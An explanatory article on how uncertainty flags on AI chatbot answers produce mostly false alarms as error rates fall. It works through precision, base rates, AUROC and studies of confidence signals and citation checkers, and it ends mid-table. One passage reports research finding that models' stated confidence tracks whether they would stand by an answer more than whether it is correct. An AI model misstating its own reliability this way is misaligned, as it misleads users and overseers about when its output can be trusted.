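# Alert fatigue from false-positive uncertainty flags on AI answers

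## What an uncertainty flag is and when it counts as false

An uncertainty flag is a visible warning that a particular AI answer, or part of it, may be wrong. AI chatbots write just as fluently when they are wrong as when they are right, so readers have little else to help them decide which answers to check. But many flagged answers turn out to be correct.

Alert fatigue is a decline in people's response to warnings after they have received many of them. Suppose someone asks a chatbot when England last won the men's football World Cup, and it answers 1966 with a "low confidence" label. The person looks it up and finds that the answer is right. The next day, the same label appears on a cooking conversion, which is also right. After twenty more checks, the person has found at most one mistake and no longer thinks it's worth a minute to look up the next flagged answer. If that answer is wrong,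 the person misses the error despite the flag.

### Flags and standing disclaimers

Most chatbots already come with a different kind of warning, a standing disclaimer that applies equally to every answer. On its help page *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?*, OpenAI asks users to check important information and lists the kinds of errors ChatGPT makes, including wrong dates and invented citations. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, call such warnings "ubiquitous" on the major platforms. Todkar notes in *The Transparency Trap* (2026) that they often repeat regardless of the topic, the confidence level or the risk. Taking them literally would mean checking everything, which hardly anyone will do.

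Because an uncertainty flag appears on some answers and not others, it can show readers which answers to check carefully, but it can also be wrong about a particular answer. A general disclaimer such as "AI can make mistakes" cannot be wrong in this way because it applies to every answer.

The disclaimer may also weaken the flag. Experiments in *The Fog of Warnings* showed that people who are used to ordinary computer notifications also respond less to security warnings that resemble them, and that the problem is smaller when the warnings look different or require a different interaction. Users are probably less likely to respond to a flag if it is in the same small grey type as the disclaimer at the bottom of the screen.

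Designers have tried several forms of flag. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed eight chatbot users mock-ups of a medical conversation. One version had a text label (high or low confidence), another a percentage, and a third a warning symbol that users could open for more detail. The fourth used hedged wording in the answer itself, such as "I can't confirm this information".

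Other flags mark only part of an answer. Villavicencio and colleagues coloured individual words red, using a darker shade for words the model had given a lower probability. Another version of their interface showed a separate score for each step of the reasoning. Google's Gemini chatbot has a "double-check" feature, which Microsoft's *Google Gemini* presents as a design example. It highlights statements in green or orange depending on how closely they match Google search results. Orange reflects a poor match with the web rather than the model's own confidence, but it still warns the reader that a statement may be wrong.

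Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues built a browser extension that uses a second AI model to audit each chatbot reply (*Safety Nudges*, 2026). The extension shows a small chip beneath the reply and highlights the suspect passage where it can identify one. The audit also covers flattery, privacy and other concerns, so not every chip or highlight is an uncertainty flag. When the audit finds nothing, the chip still appears, with a message that no problem was found. Most designs leave the reader to infer this.

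A percentage can appear under every answer, so, unlike the other forms, it needs a threshold at which it counts as a flag, and someone has to choose that threshold. In the mock-ups by Warren and colleagues, 85% stood for high confidence and 30% for low. Nobody would call the 85% a flag, although it leaves a 15% chance of error if taken at face value. It also matters whether the number measures confidence or uncertainty. Villavicencio and colleagues displayed uncertainty, so 30% was mildly reassuring in their study, whereas it was a warning in the mock-ups.

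### The four outcomes

An answer can be right or wrong, and flagged or unflagged, so there are four possible outcomes. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) counted all four in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, to write an "uncertain" marker whenever its reasoning reached an unreliable point, and tested it on 1,100 held-out factual questions. They meant the marker to trigger a document search rather than warn a human reader, but the outcomes can be counted the same way. The percentages below are shares of all answers in their test.

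| | Answer is wrong | Answer is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Flag | True flag: 38.5% | False flag: 19.2% |
| No flag | Missed error: 14.4% | Correct silence: 27.9% |

Guo and colleagues give the World Cup question as an example of a false flag. The model answered 1966 and correctly recalled the 4–2 win over West Germany, then put the marker beside a muddled remark that it was unclear when England had last won, since they had not won since. They say false flags mainly arise this way, when the marker refers to a side issue and the answer itself is correct. Their missed errors look quite different. When asked which sport has positions called driver, bucket, hole and point, the model answered golf instead of water polo, in a single line and without a marker.

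The standard measures come straight from the table:

- The base rate of error is the share of all answers that are wrong: 38.5 + 14.4 = 52.9%.
- The flagging rate is the share of all answers that carry a flag: 38.5 + 19.2 = 57.7%.
- Recall is the share of wrong answers that carry a flag: 38.5 / 52.9, or about 73%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of correct answers that carry a flag: 19.2 / 47.1, or about 41%.
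- Precision, also called positive predictive value, is the share of flagged answers that are wrong: 38.5 / 57.7, or about 67%.

The marker's precision of 67% is not far above what a standing disclaimer would have achieved. A disclaimer on every answer in this test would have had a recall of 100%, a false-positive rate of 100% and a precision of 52.9%, because the model got that share of the questions wrong. Unlike the disclaimer, the marker leaves 42% of the answers unflagged, but it misses about a quarter of the errors.

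Many systems compute an uncertainty score and show a flag when it crosses a threshold. Setting the threshold to flag more answers catches more errors but also flags more correct answers. Researchers use AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to compare scores without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a score ranks a random wrong answer as more doubtful than a random correct one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

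Compliance with a flag means acting on it when it appears, and reliance means taking its absence as a sign that all is well. Reliance would have been risky in the test by Guo and colleagues, where about a third of the unmarked answers were wrong (14.4 out of 42.3). Hospital researchers usually count overrides, in which a clinician dismisses an alert and carries on with the original order.

These numbers all depend on the answer key. One question in Guo and colleagues' paper is who released the 2012 record "Red". The key lists Big Machine Records, so "Taylor Swift" counts as an error, and a flag on it would count as true. Many readers would accept "Taylor Swift" and call the flag false.

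### Two meanings of "false alarm rate"

Research on warnings outside AI often reports a "false alarm rate", which can mean either the share of alerts that were false or the share of harmless cases that set off an alert. The two can differ enormously. CAWCR's *Finley Tornados*, a worked example from an Australian weather research centre, gives the counts for a set of tornado forecasts from 1884. The forecaster, Finley, predicted a tornado 100 times and was wrong 72 times, so 72% of the alerts were false. No tornado occurred on 2,752 occasions, and Finley predicted one on 72 of them, so 2.6% of the harmless cases set off an alert. For uncertainty flags, the 72% is one minus the precision, and the 2.6% is the false-positive rate.

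Overall accuracy does not solve this problem. Finley's tornado forecasts were 96.6% correct, but a critic pointed out that he could have reached 98.2% by never forecasting a tornado.

Both usages are in print. Barnes, Gruntfest and colleagues (2007) put the false alarm rate of US tornado warnings in 2003 at 0.76, meaning roughly three warnings in four were false. UCAR, a US consortium for atmospheric research, instead divides false alarms by all non-events. Barnes and colleagues later wrote in a correction, *CORRIGENDUM* (2009), that their term should have been "false alarm *ratio*". They had also surveyed American Meteorological Society journals from 2001 to 2007 and found that 10 of the 26 articles using these terms departed from the accepted definitions.

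Anyone comparing studies of alarms therefore has to check what each false-alarm rate is a percentage of. For alert fatigue, the 72% is more relevant, because people who receive warnings find out how many were false, at least when they check. They have no reason to count the 2,680 times Finley correctly forecast no tornado.

### Accurate flags that are mostly false

Even when the denominator is right, calling some flags "false" can be misleading. A signal is well calibrated when its stated probabilities match the observed shares. For example, a flag that means "30% likely to be wrong" is well calibrated if 30% of the answers carrying it are wrong. The other 70% are correct, and a flag on a correct answer is by definition false, so even a perfectly calibrated flag at this level is false 70% of the time.

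Even a signal that works correctly will also produce runs of false flags. If errors are independent, the chance that a user's first five flags are all false is 0.7 to the fifth power, or about 17%. About one user in six would therefore begin with five checks that find no error.

The same arithmetic applies to a flag that covers a range of probabilities. Suppose a designer flags every answer with at least a 20% estimated chance of being wrong, and the estimates are well calibrated. The expected precision is the average estimate across the flagged answers. If that average is below 50%, most flags will be false. Better calibration cannot fix this, because the estimates are already well calibrated. Raising precision would require either a higher threshold, which leaves more errors unflagged, or a signal that better separates right answers from wrong ones.

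An uncertainty flag can be useful even if it often marks correct answers. If 30% of flagged answers were wrong and only 3% of the others, flagged answers would be ten times as likely to be wrong. That is a good reason to check a drug dose, but maybe not the release year of a film. However, users who look up flagged answers would still find that most are correct.

How people interpret that experience depends on what they thought the mark meant, and the eight people Warren and colleagues interviewed did not agree. Some read a confidence percentage as the probability that the answer was correct. Others read it as the proportion of the response that was accurate, or the proportion that came from the cited source, and several switched between readings during a single interview. Someone who reads 30% as a probability would not be surprised by a fully correct answer, but someone who reads it as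 the proportion that was accurate would see a mistake, since most of the text should have been inaccurate.

When the researchers raised the possibility of low confidence on a correct answer, the interviewees generally found it "confusing but acceptable". They minded high confidence on a wrong answer far more. But they were imagining a single case, and they might not be as tolerant after fifty.

A flag on part of an answer can be justified even when the answer is right. The marker in the World Cup example sat beside a muddled sentence, so it is a false flag if scored against the final answer but arguably a true one if scored against that sentence.

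Hospital research can also treat an alert as "false" when it is correct but makes no difference to the patient's care, such as a warning about a genuine drug interaction that doesn't matter for that patient. PSNet's *Alert Fatigue* (2019), a primer from a US patient-safety agency, describes the vast majority of alerts from computerized ordering systems as clinically inconsequential, so that clinicians should usually ignore them. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) had more than a million alerts and could not judge each by hand, so they used repeats for the same patient as a stand-in for uninformative ones. Hospital figures are therefore an imperfect guide to flags on correct answers.

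### Three routes to alert fatigue

Ancker and colleagues also complain that the concept of alert fatigue is poorly defined. At least three different things can make people stop responding:

- Learned discounting is responding less to a warning because experience shows that it is often false.
- Habituation is noticing a repeated stimulus less, whether or not it is accurate; the formal definition quoted in *Habituation to pain*, a research review, excludes tired senses and muscles as the cause.
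- Overload is having more warnings than one has the time or attention to sort, a complaint that hospital staff made in the interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*.

The remedies differ. Higher precision should reduce learned discounting, but even a flawless flag could cause habituation if it looks the same every time. To reduce habituation, Ancker and colleagues suggest retiring older alerts or changing how they look. To reduce overload, they suggest cutting uninformative alerts or the workload itself.

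## Why rarer errors mean a larger share of false flags

The share of flags that are false depends on how often the model is wrong as well as on how good the detector is. When a model makes few mistakes, the detector has few wrong answers to flag and many correct ones it could flag by accident. Most flags can therefore be false even when the detector is fairly good, and the share of false flags tends to grow as models improve.

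### Working out precision

If 5% of 1,000 answers are wrong, a detector with a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 20% flags 40 of the 50 wrong answers. It also flags 20% of the 950 correct answers, which makes 190 false flags. A user who checks all 230 flagged answers finds 40 errors, a precision of about 17%.

The general formula is a case of Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of something (here, an error) once there is evidence for it (a flag):

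precision = recall × base rate / (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

The numerator is the share of all answers that carry a true flag. The denominator adds the share that carry a false flag, so it equals the flagging rate. The table applies the formula to the same detector at several base rates, using 1,000 answers for each.

| Base rate of error | True flags | False flags | Precision | Unflagged answers that are wrong |
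|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400 | 100 | 80% | 100 of 500 (20%) |
| 20% | 160 | 160 | 50% | 40 of 680 (5.9%) |
| 10% | 80 | 180 | 31% | 20 of 740 (2.7%) |
| 5% | 40 | 190 | 17% | 10 of 770 (1.3%) |
| 2% | 16 | 196 | 7.5% | 4 of 788 (0.5%) |

When the base rate falls from 20% to 2%, the number of true flags drops by 90%, while the number of false flags rises slightly, from 160 to 196, because there are more correct answers to flag. The user still sees a flag on about one answer in five, but now has to check 13 flagged answers instead of two to find one mistake.

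The user is still better off with the more accurate model, which makes a tenth as many errors, but a flagged answer is now much less likely to be wrong. At a base error rate of 2%, a flagged answer has a 7.5% chance of being wrong, not much higher than the 5.9% chance for an unflagged answer at a base error rate of 20%. Someone who was happy to leave unflagged answers unchecked before the upgrade could reasonably leave flagged ones unchecked after it, if the stakes are the same.

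A flag multiplies the odds of an error by the detector's recall divided by its false-positive rate. For this detector, that ratio is 4. At a base rate of 5%, a flag therefore raises the odds of an error from 1:19 to 4:19. For at least half of the flags to be true, the ratio must be at least 19 at a base rate of 5% and at least 49 at 2%. If recall stays at 80%, the false-positive rate can be no more than 4.2% in the first case and 1.6% in the second.

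All of this assumes that the detector performs equally well on the old and new models, which it may not. If the new model mainly avoids the mistakes that were easy to detect, recall will be lower on those that remain. A drop in recall from 80% to 60% would reduce precision at a 5% base rate from 17% to 14%. But a better model might also be more clearly confident when it is right, which would lower the false-positive rate. Halving that rate to 10%, with recall at 80%, would raise precision from 17% to 30%, which is still below the 50% precision when the model was wrong a fifth of the time.

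### The same problem in intrusion detection

Computer security had this problem long before chatbots did. An intrusion detection system searches network traffic and logs for signs of an attack, and nearly everything it examines is harmless. Suppose 20 of every million log records come from attacks. A detector that catches all 20 and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the harmless records will also produce about 1,000 false alerts, so its precision, the share of alerts that are correct, will be about 2%.

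Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, credit a researcher named Axelsson with formalising the argument for this field. They say that it still drives alert fatigue among security analysts two decades later. They also cite measurements from one large security operation, where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to true attacks. That is a precision of one in 10,000. (It is a share of alerts, so the share of all events that were attacks would normally be lower still.)

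The share of false flags on chatbot answers is unlikely to get that high soon, because chatbots are wrong far more often than log records are malicious. The exact share depends on the chatbot's error rate.

### How often chatbot answers are wrong

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it published the share of ChatGPT responses that contained at least one major factual error, based on traffic with web browsing switched on. The models can be compared in pairs, because OpenAI describes gpt-5-main as the successor to GPT-4o and gpt-5-thinking as the successor to o3. The last column below shows the calculated precision that the detector with 80% recall and a 20% false-positive rate would have at each error rate.

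| Model | Responses with a major error | Precision of the example detector |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20.6% | 51% |
| gpt-5-main | 11.6% | 34% |
| o3 | 22.0% | 53% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.8% | 17% |

A company that built this detector for o3 and kept it for gpt-5-thinking would have seen the number of false flags per true flag rise from about one to five.

These results depend heavily on what counts as an error. OpenAI also found that 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's individual claims were incorrect, and that an average response had 7.2 correct claims. If the incorrect claims were scattered at random, roughly 29% of responses would contain at least one, although only 4.8% contained a major one. The example detector would then have a precision of about 62%, if it caught minor errors as reliably as major ones and the user counted both. For a user who only cares about major errors, its precision would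 be 17%.

In another measurement, in December 2025, OpenAI used an AI grader with web access to look for factual errors in responses to prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, according to its safety report for GPT-5.2, *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). The news site Aigazine reports that 8.8% of responses from GPT-5.1 Thinking and 5.8% from GPT-5.2 Thinking had a major error. With that decrease in errors, the example detector's precision would have dropped from 28% to 20%.

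Adding these numbers to the August table would be a mistake. Aigazine also lists GPT-5 Thinking, whose rate of responses with major errors rose from 4.8% in August to 7.3%, while its rate of incorrect claims fell from 4.5% to 1.1%. The two rates moved in opposite directions for nominally the same model, so the prompts, the grading or the way of counting claims had probably changed.

Models that grade chatbot answers also produce a larger share of false flags when errors are rare. OpenAI cautions in *Introducing GPT-5.2* that the models that detected the errors can make errors too. Suppose 3% of responses are wrong, and a grader catches all of them but also flags 2% of the correct ones. The measured error rate will be 4.9%, and about two in five of the flagged responses will be correct. Error rates therefore become harder to measure as chatbots improve. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026)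 similarly cautions that automated labels for disallowed content may lack precision when the behaviour is rare.

For its 2026 models, OpenAI has mostly reported tests on prompts likely to provoke errors. In April, July and September, it used conversations in which users had reported a factual mistake by an earlier model. In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI says it expects error rates on this set to be much higher than in production, and reports that Astra made substantially fewer factual errors on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

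In August, OpenAI compared the new GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-5.5 Instant, the previous ChatGPT model, on three sets of difficult prompts: fact-heavy conversations, user-reported failures, and medical, legal and financial questions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that the new model's factual error rate was roughly 60% lower on all three. Converting that reduction into a production error rate requires knowing the old model's error rate in production. If the old model had been wrong in 10% of ordinary responses and the same reduction applied, the new one would be wrong in 4%, and the example detector's precision would fall from 31% to 14%.

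So errors are clearly getting rarer, but these tests don't measure how rare they are in ordinary use. Given the rates of around 5% or 6% in 2025 and the improvements since, 2% to 5% seems a reasonable guess for major errors by a strong model with web search.

### Why tests on hard questions flatter a detector

The base rate of errors is much higher on hard questions. SimpleQA is a set of short factual questions that are difficult to answer from memory. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* gives SimpleQA results for two small models. The older model, o4-mini, answered 75% of the questions wrongly and declined to answer 1%, while the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 26% wrongly and declined to answer 52%.

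Flags matter only for the answers a model gives. Excluding refusals, o4-mini was wrong 76% of the time and the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini 54%. The example detector would have a precision of 93% on o4-mini and 83% on gpt-5-thinking-mini, compared with 17% on ordinary traffic where 5% of answers are wrong.

Guo and colleagues' marker, for example, reached 67% precision in large part because the error rate in its test was 53%. If the error rate in use were 5%, and the marker's recall and false-positive rate stayed the same, its precision would be about 9%. More than nine in ten flags would then be false, although someone who read only the test result would expect most of them to be true.

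The share of flags that are correct can also vary widely between users. Someone who asks a chatbot about obscure historical dates gets more wrong answers than someone who asks for cooking conversions, so more of their flags are correct, provided the detector works equally well on both topics. A company's average precision is therefore a poor estimate for either person.

A model trained to decline questions it is unsure about avoids many of the wrong answers that a flag would most easily have caught, which lowers the base rate of errors. The wrong answers that remain are probably the ones the model was confident about, so recall may fall too. A lower base rate and lower recall both reduce precision.

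### Citation checkers at a realistic base rate

Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) worked through this arithmetic in *HALLMARK* for AI tools that look for made-up references in scientific papers. They assembled 2,526 reference entries. Some were genuine records from a computer science database, and the rest were fakes, mostly made by changing details of a genuine entry, such as swapping the authors or altering a word or two of the title. Language models then judged from memory whether each entry was genuine.

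The table gives results on the study's main set of 1,119 entries, and the precision Kim and colleagues calculated for two lower base rates. "DOI lookup" is a program that only checks whether a paper's identification number exists.

| Checker | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision at 2% base rate | Precision at 5% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% | 16.3% | 33.4% |
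| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.6% | 15.4% | 10.7% | 23.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.6% | 16.1% | 10.4% | 23.0% |
| DOI lookup | 21.8% | 4.3% | 9.4% | 21.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.7% | 41.1% | 4.0% | 9.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1% | 70.2% | 2.6% | 6.4% |

About 54% of the entries in the set were fakes, so GPT-5.1's precision there is a reasonable 71%. If only 2% were fakes, the rate that Kim and colleagues consider realistic for a conference, its precision would be 4.0%, and 24 of every 25 flagged references would be genuine.

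The checkers' ranking depends on recall divided by the false-positive rate, the same multiplier as before. DOI lookup has the lowest false-positive rate in the table but ranks below both Claude models because it catches few fakes. Gemini ranks first on precision but misses more than half of the fakes. Even with the Claude models, a conference that wanted to catch nine in ten fakes would have to accept about nine false flags for every true one.

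Even a 2% base rate may be too high. Kim and colleagues cite an audit by GPTZero, a company that makes AI-detection software, which found fabricated citations in 53 of the 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a major AI conference. That is about 1.1% of papers. Most papers have dozens of references, so the share of references that are fabricated would be much smaller unless the audit missed many. At a base rate of 0.5%, precision is 2.9% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 1.0% for GPT-5.1. At 30%, which might apply to suspicious submissions, precision rises to 71.6% and 46.6%.

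A better checker helps, but not enough to make most flags true. Kim and colleagues also built a rule-based tool that looks references up in databases and passes uncertain ones to a language model. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the model and unresolved references counted as fakes, the tool reached a recall of 99.0% and a false-positive rate of 3.7%. If 2% of references were fake, its precision would be about 35%, or almost two false flags for every true one. The researchers treat the tool's scores as an upper bound because they designed it alongside the test.

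False-positive rates also varied. GPT-5.1's rose from 41% to 76% on papers from 2024 and 2025, because the model tended to flag papers it did not recognise. In a smaller test with four models, rewording the prompt changed a model's rate by 10 to 37 percentage points. This makes a fixed threshold unreliable. A chatbot that flags whatever is unfamiliar would do worst on recent events, although it may also make more mistakes there, which would offset some of the loss in precision.

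### Long answers collect false flags

So far each answer has had one chance to receive a false flag. A design that checks every claim gives a long answer many chances. If each correct claim has a 5% chance of a false flag, independent of the others, an answer with ten correct claims has about a 60% chance (0.95 to the tenth power) of receiving none. About 40% of such answers therefore carry at least one false flag.

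For an answer with *n* correct claims, the formula is:

chance of at least one false flag = 1 − (1 − false-positive rate per claim)ⁿ

At the same 5% rate per claim, an answer with seven claims, close to the average in OpenAI's August 2025 figures, has a 30% chance of at least one false flag. With twenty claims, the chance is 64%. To keep the chance of a false flag to 5% for a ten-claim answer, the rate per claim would have to be about 0.5%, a tenth as high.

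An answer with more claims is more likely to contain an error as well as a false flag, but the error rate per claim is lower. Suppose 1% of claims are wrong, and a detector flags 80% of the wrong claims and 5% of the correct ones. Among 1,000 answers with ten claims each, about 904 are fully correct, and 363 of those carry a false flag. The other 96 contain an error, and 84 of them carry a flag. A user would therefore see 447 flagged answers, and fewer than one in five would contain a mistake. In about seven of the 84, only correct claims would be flagged, so the reader would check the wrong sentence.

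The 40% figure holds only if false flags are independent, and they probably come in clusters. A detector that flags one unfamiliar name may flag every sentence about that person. At the extreme, if either all ten claims in an answer got a false flag or none did, only 5% of correct answers would have any. For real detectors, the share should usually fall between 5% and 40%.

False flags also accumulate across a reference list. Even the 3.7% false-positive rate of Kim and colleagues' best checker would put at least one false flag on 78% of papers with 40 genuine references, if the false flags were independent. They also accumulate when a checker consults several sources and flags an item if any of them fails to confirm it. Many genuine papers are missing from at least one of the three databases Kim and colleagues tested, so flagging a reference when any one database had no match gave a false-positive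 rate of 73%. Flagging only when all three had no match cut the rate to 4.9%, but recall fell from 84% to 25%.

Newer models may make this worse by writing more. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that, on user-reported conversations, GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often. OpenAI attributes the gap to GPT-5.5 making more claims per response. Extra claims also give a detector more correct sentences to flag by mistake. If an answer grew from ten correct claims to thirteen, the chance of at least one false flag would rise from 40% to 49% at the same 5% rate per claim.

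## How many false flags current confidence signals produce

Some real signals perform about as well as the hypothetical detector in the previous examples, which had 80% recall and a 20% false-positive rate, but many are much worse. To catch 80% of errors, the best signals in 2026 tests would flag roughly one in six correct answers, and weaker ones would flag more than half. If 5% of answers are wrong, about 80% to 93% of the flags would be false.

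### Five ways to get a doubt score

Before writing each token (a word or piece of a word), a language model computes a probability for every token it could write next. On a multiple-choice question, the confidence score is the probability of the letter the model chose. For a longer answer, the score is usually the average of the logarithms of the token probabilities. Suppose a model writes "1966" as two tokens, "19" with a probability of 0.95 and "66" with a probability of 0.60. The average logarithm is −0.28, which corresponds to a typical probability of 0.75 per token. This score depends on wording as well as truth. If a model could equally well write "Paris" or "The capital is Paris", it splits its probability between the two, so either answer looks less certain than it should.

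A simpler option is to ask the model how sure it is. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) did this in a separate step after each answer, using either a number from 0 to 100 or ten labelled classes. Another version asks the model whether its answer is true or false and uses the probability it gives to "false" as the doubt score.

Repeated sampling means asking the same question several times, with some randomness in the output, and checking whether the answers agree. To measure semantic entropy, a program groups the answers by meaning and computes −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of answers in each group. The result is 0.50 if eight of ten answers are 1966 and two are 1970, 0 if all ten have the same meaning, and 2.3 if all ten have different meanings. SelfCheckGPT, another method, looks for contradictions between the original answer and the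 extra ones. Both methods need many more runs of the model, and neither can catch a mistake that the model repeats every time.

A probe uses the model's internal activations, the lists of numbers each layer produces as it processes text. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) built one from 50 questions with known answers. For each question, they subtracted the average activations for the wrong answers from the activations for the right one. They then averaged these differences over the 50 questions to get a single list of numbers. To score a new answer, they multiplied its activations by this list, entry by entry, and added up the results. A low total suggests the answer is wrong.

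The last option is a separate checking model, which reads the question, the answer and sometimes source documents, then returns a verdict or a score. Elangovan and colleagues' browser extension works this way. The checker can also be wrong, and every check takes time and money, as Freyer, Glauert and colleagues (2026) point out in *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions*. A checker that returns only a yes or no has no threshold to adjust.

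The confidence signals a designer can use depend on access to the model. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compares 16 detectors and sorts them into those that need only text, those that need token probabilities and those that need the model's internals. A designer building on a closed chatbot may have only the text, which leaves stated confidence, repeated sampling and a separate checker.

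### Turning an AUROC into a false-positive rate

Many studies report an AUROC without a false-positive rate, so a designer can't tell how many correct answers would carry a flag. The designer can estimate this by assuming that the doubt scores follow two bell curves of equal width, one for correct answers and one for wrong ones. Let *d* be the distance between their centres, in standard deviations.

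Now take the score of a random wrong answer and subtract the score of a random correct one. The difference also follows a bell curve, with a mean of *d* and a standard deviation of √2, because the variances add up. The AUROC is the chance that this difference is positive, or Φ(d/√2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Solving for *d* gives:

d = √2 · Φ⁻¹(AUROC)

To catch 80% of the wrong answers, the threshold has to be 0.84 standard deviations below the centre of their curve. The share of correct answers above any threshold is:

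false-positive rate = Φ(Φ⁻¹(recall) − d)

For an AUROC of 0.8, *d* is 1.19. At 80% recall, the false-positive rate is Φ(0.84 − 1.19), or about 36%. The table lists results for several AUROCs, with precision calculated by Bayes' rule, assuming 5% of answers are wrong.

| AUROC | False-positive rate at 80% recall | Precision | False-positive rate at 50% recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 54% | 7% | 23% | 10% |
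| 0.80 | 36% | 10% | 12% | 18% |
| 0.90 | 17% | 20% | 3.5% | 43% |
| 0.95 | 7% | 38% | 1.0% | 72% |

At 80% recall, nine in ten flags from a detector with an AUROC of 0.8 would be false. For half of the flags to be true at that recall, the detector would need an AUROC of about 0.97. The illustrative detector with a 20% false-positive rate corresponds to an AUROC of 0.88.

### Testing the formula on decision models

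Real scores don't follow perfect bell curves. Freyer and colleagues published counts as well as AUROCs, so we can use their results to check how far off the formula is. They tested 13 decision models, which choose from a fixed list of options and return a probability for each, on MedQA, a set of 1,273 four-option medical exam questions. The AUROCs ranged from 0.766 to 0.901.

The table shows what would happen if an interface flagged every answer with a probability below 0.90. Recall and the actual false-positive rate come from the published counts. The formula gives the predicted rate from the model's AUROC and its recall at this threshold.

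| Model | AUROC | Recall | Actual false-positive rate | Predicted false-positive rate | Precision at 5% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decider V1.1 27B | 0.901 | 81% | 16% | 18% | 21% |
| JEV 1.13 | 0.901 | 90% | 23% | 29% | 17% |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | 0.895 | 81% | 16% | 19% | 21% |
| Solar Decide | 0.811 | 50% | 14% | 11% | 16% |
| Kev 4B | 0.784 | 99% | 78% | 86% | 6% |
| Clef Flash | 0.766 | 86% | 53% | 52% | 8% |

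For these models, the formula is off by at most about eight percentage points in either direction, which is good enough for a rough estimate.

The same threshold gives very different results on different models. Flagging answers with a probability below 0.90 misses half of Solar Decide's errors, but flags most of Kev 4B's correct answers. Models with similar probabilities can also differ in accuracy. Among answers with a probability of at least 0.90, both JEV and Solar Decide had an average probability of about 0.98, but JEV was right 98% of the time and Solar Decide only 89%. A company that switched models and kept its old threshold could easily multiply its false flags.

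Some scores also change when the same question is asked again. JEV returned the same probability for its chosen answer in all three runs on only 45% of questions. The changes were small on average (about 0.014), but an answer near the threshold could be flagged in one run and not in another.

The best decision models did well, but multiple-choice exams are an easy setting for this kind of signal. The model only has to compare four given options, whereas a chatbot has to come up with the answer itself. The questions are also public, so the models may have seen them in training. The most accurate decision model got 89% of the questions right, while GPT-6.1 Sol, an ordinary generative model, got 97%, and its remaining mistakes may be harder to detect.

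### Token probability and stated confidence

Kumaran compared token probability with stated confidence in four models that answered without step-by-step reasoning: Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B. The models answered multiple-choice versions of SimpleQA questions and questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult test covering many academic subjects.

| Signal | AUROC | Estimated false-positive rate at 80% recall |
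|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.62–0.80 | 36–66% |
| Stated confidence, 0 to 100 | 0.51–0.68 | 57–79% |
| Stated confidence, ten classes | 0.53–0.65 | 62–77% |

Flagging 80% of answers at random would also give 80% recall and an 80% false-positive rate, so at the low end, stated confidence was almost useless as a warning.

Kumaran's explanation is that stated confidence reflects how likely a model is to stand by its answer more than how likely the answer is to be right. After collecting confidence ratings, Kumaran showed each model its answer and had it choose whether to give that answer to a user or reply "I don't know". In most tests, stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted correctness, while token probability predicted both about equally well. The gap for stated confidence also appeared in four reasoning models. A flag based on stated confidence might therefore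 mostly mark answers the model would withhold, many of which are correct.

The gap between the two signals is sometimes smaller. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 27B answer 7,227 trivia questions in its own words. Token probability had an AUROC of 0.76 and stated confidence 0.74. By the formula, either signal would flag a little under half of the correct answers at 80% recall.

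They also showed Gemma its own answers and asked whether each one was correct. It accepted 98% of the correct answers and 68% of the wrong ones. If its rejections were used as flags, recall would be 32% and the false-positive rate 2%. At a 5% base rate, precision would be about 46% (40% to 53%, allowing for rounding in the 2%). That is more than twice the precision of the best decision models above, but the check would miss about two thirds of the errors.

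Gemma was much better at rejecting wrong answers that the researchers had supplied than at rejecting its own. The separation *d* was 1.67 for its own answers (AUROC 0.88), 2.57 for plausible supplied answers (AUROC 0.97) and 5.08 for supplied answers unrelated to the question. A test with planted mistakes can therefore make a checker look better than it would be on a model's own mistakes.

This is a reason to be cautious about the citation checkers in Kim and colleagues' study, where most of the fake references were altered versions of real ones. Using the formula to work backwards from recall and false-positive rate gives an AUROC of about 0.95 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 0.80 for GPT-5.1 on that task. References that a chatbot invents by itself could be easier or harder to spot.

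### When nearly every score is above 90

A threshold can only separate answers that have different scores. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave models from six companies 41 questions about a folder of invented financial documents. Each model answered every question three times and stated its confidence from 0 to 100. The folder held only the documents needed for the answer in the easier condition, and many irrelevant documents as well in the harder one.

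In the easier condition, GPT-5.6 Sol gave all 123 of its answers a confidence of 90 or more, including the 21 that were wrong. An interface that flagged answers below 90 would have flagged none of them. The next table applies the same rule to the harder condition, leaving out the few answers without a numeric confidence.

| Model | Wrong answers flagged | Correct answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
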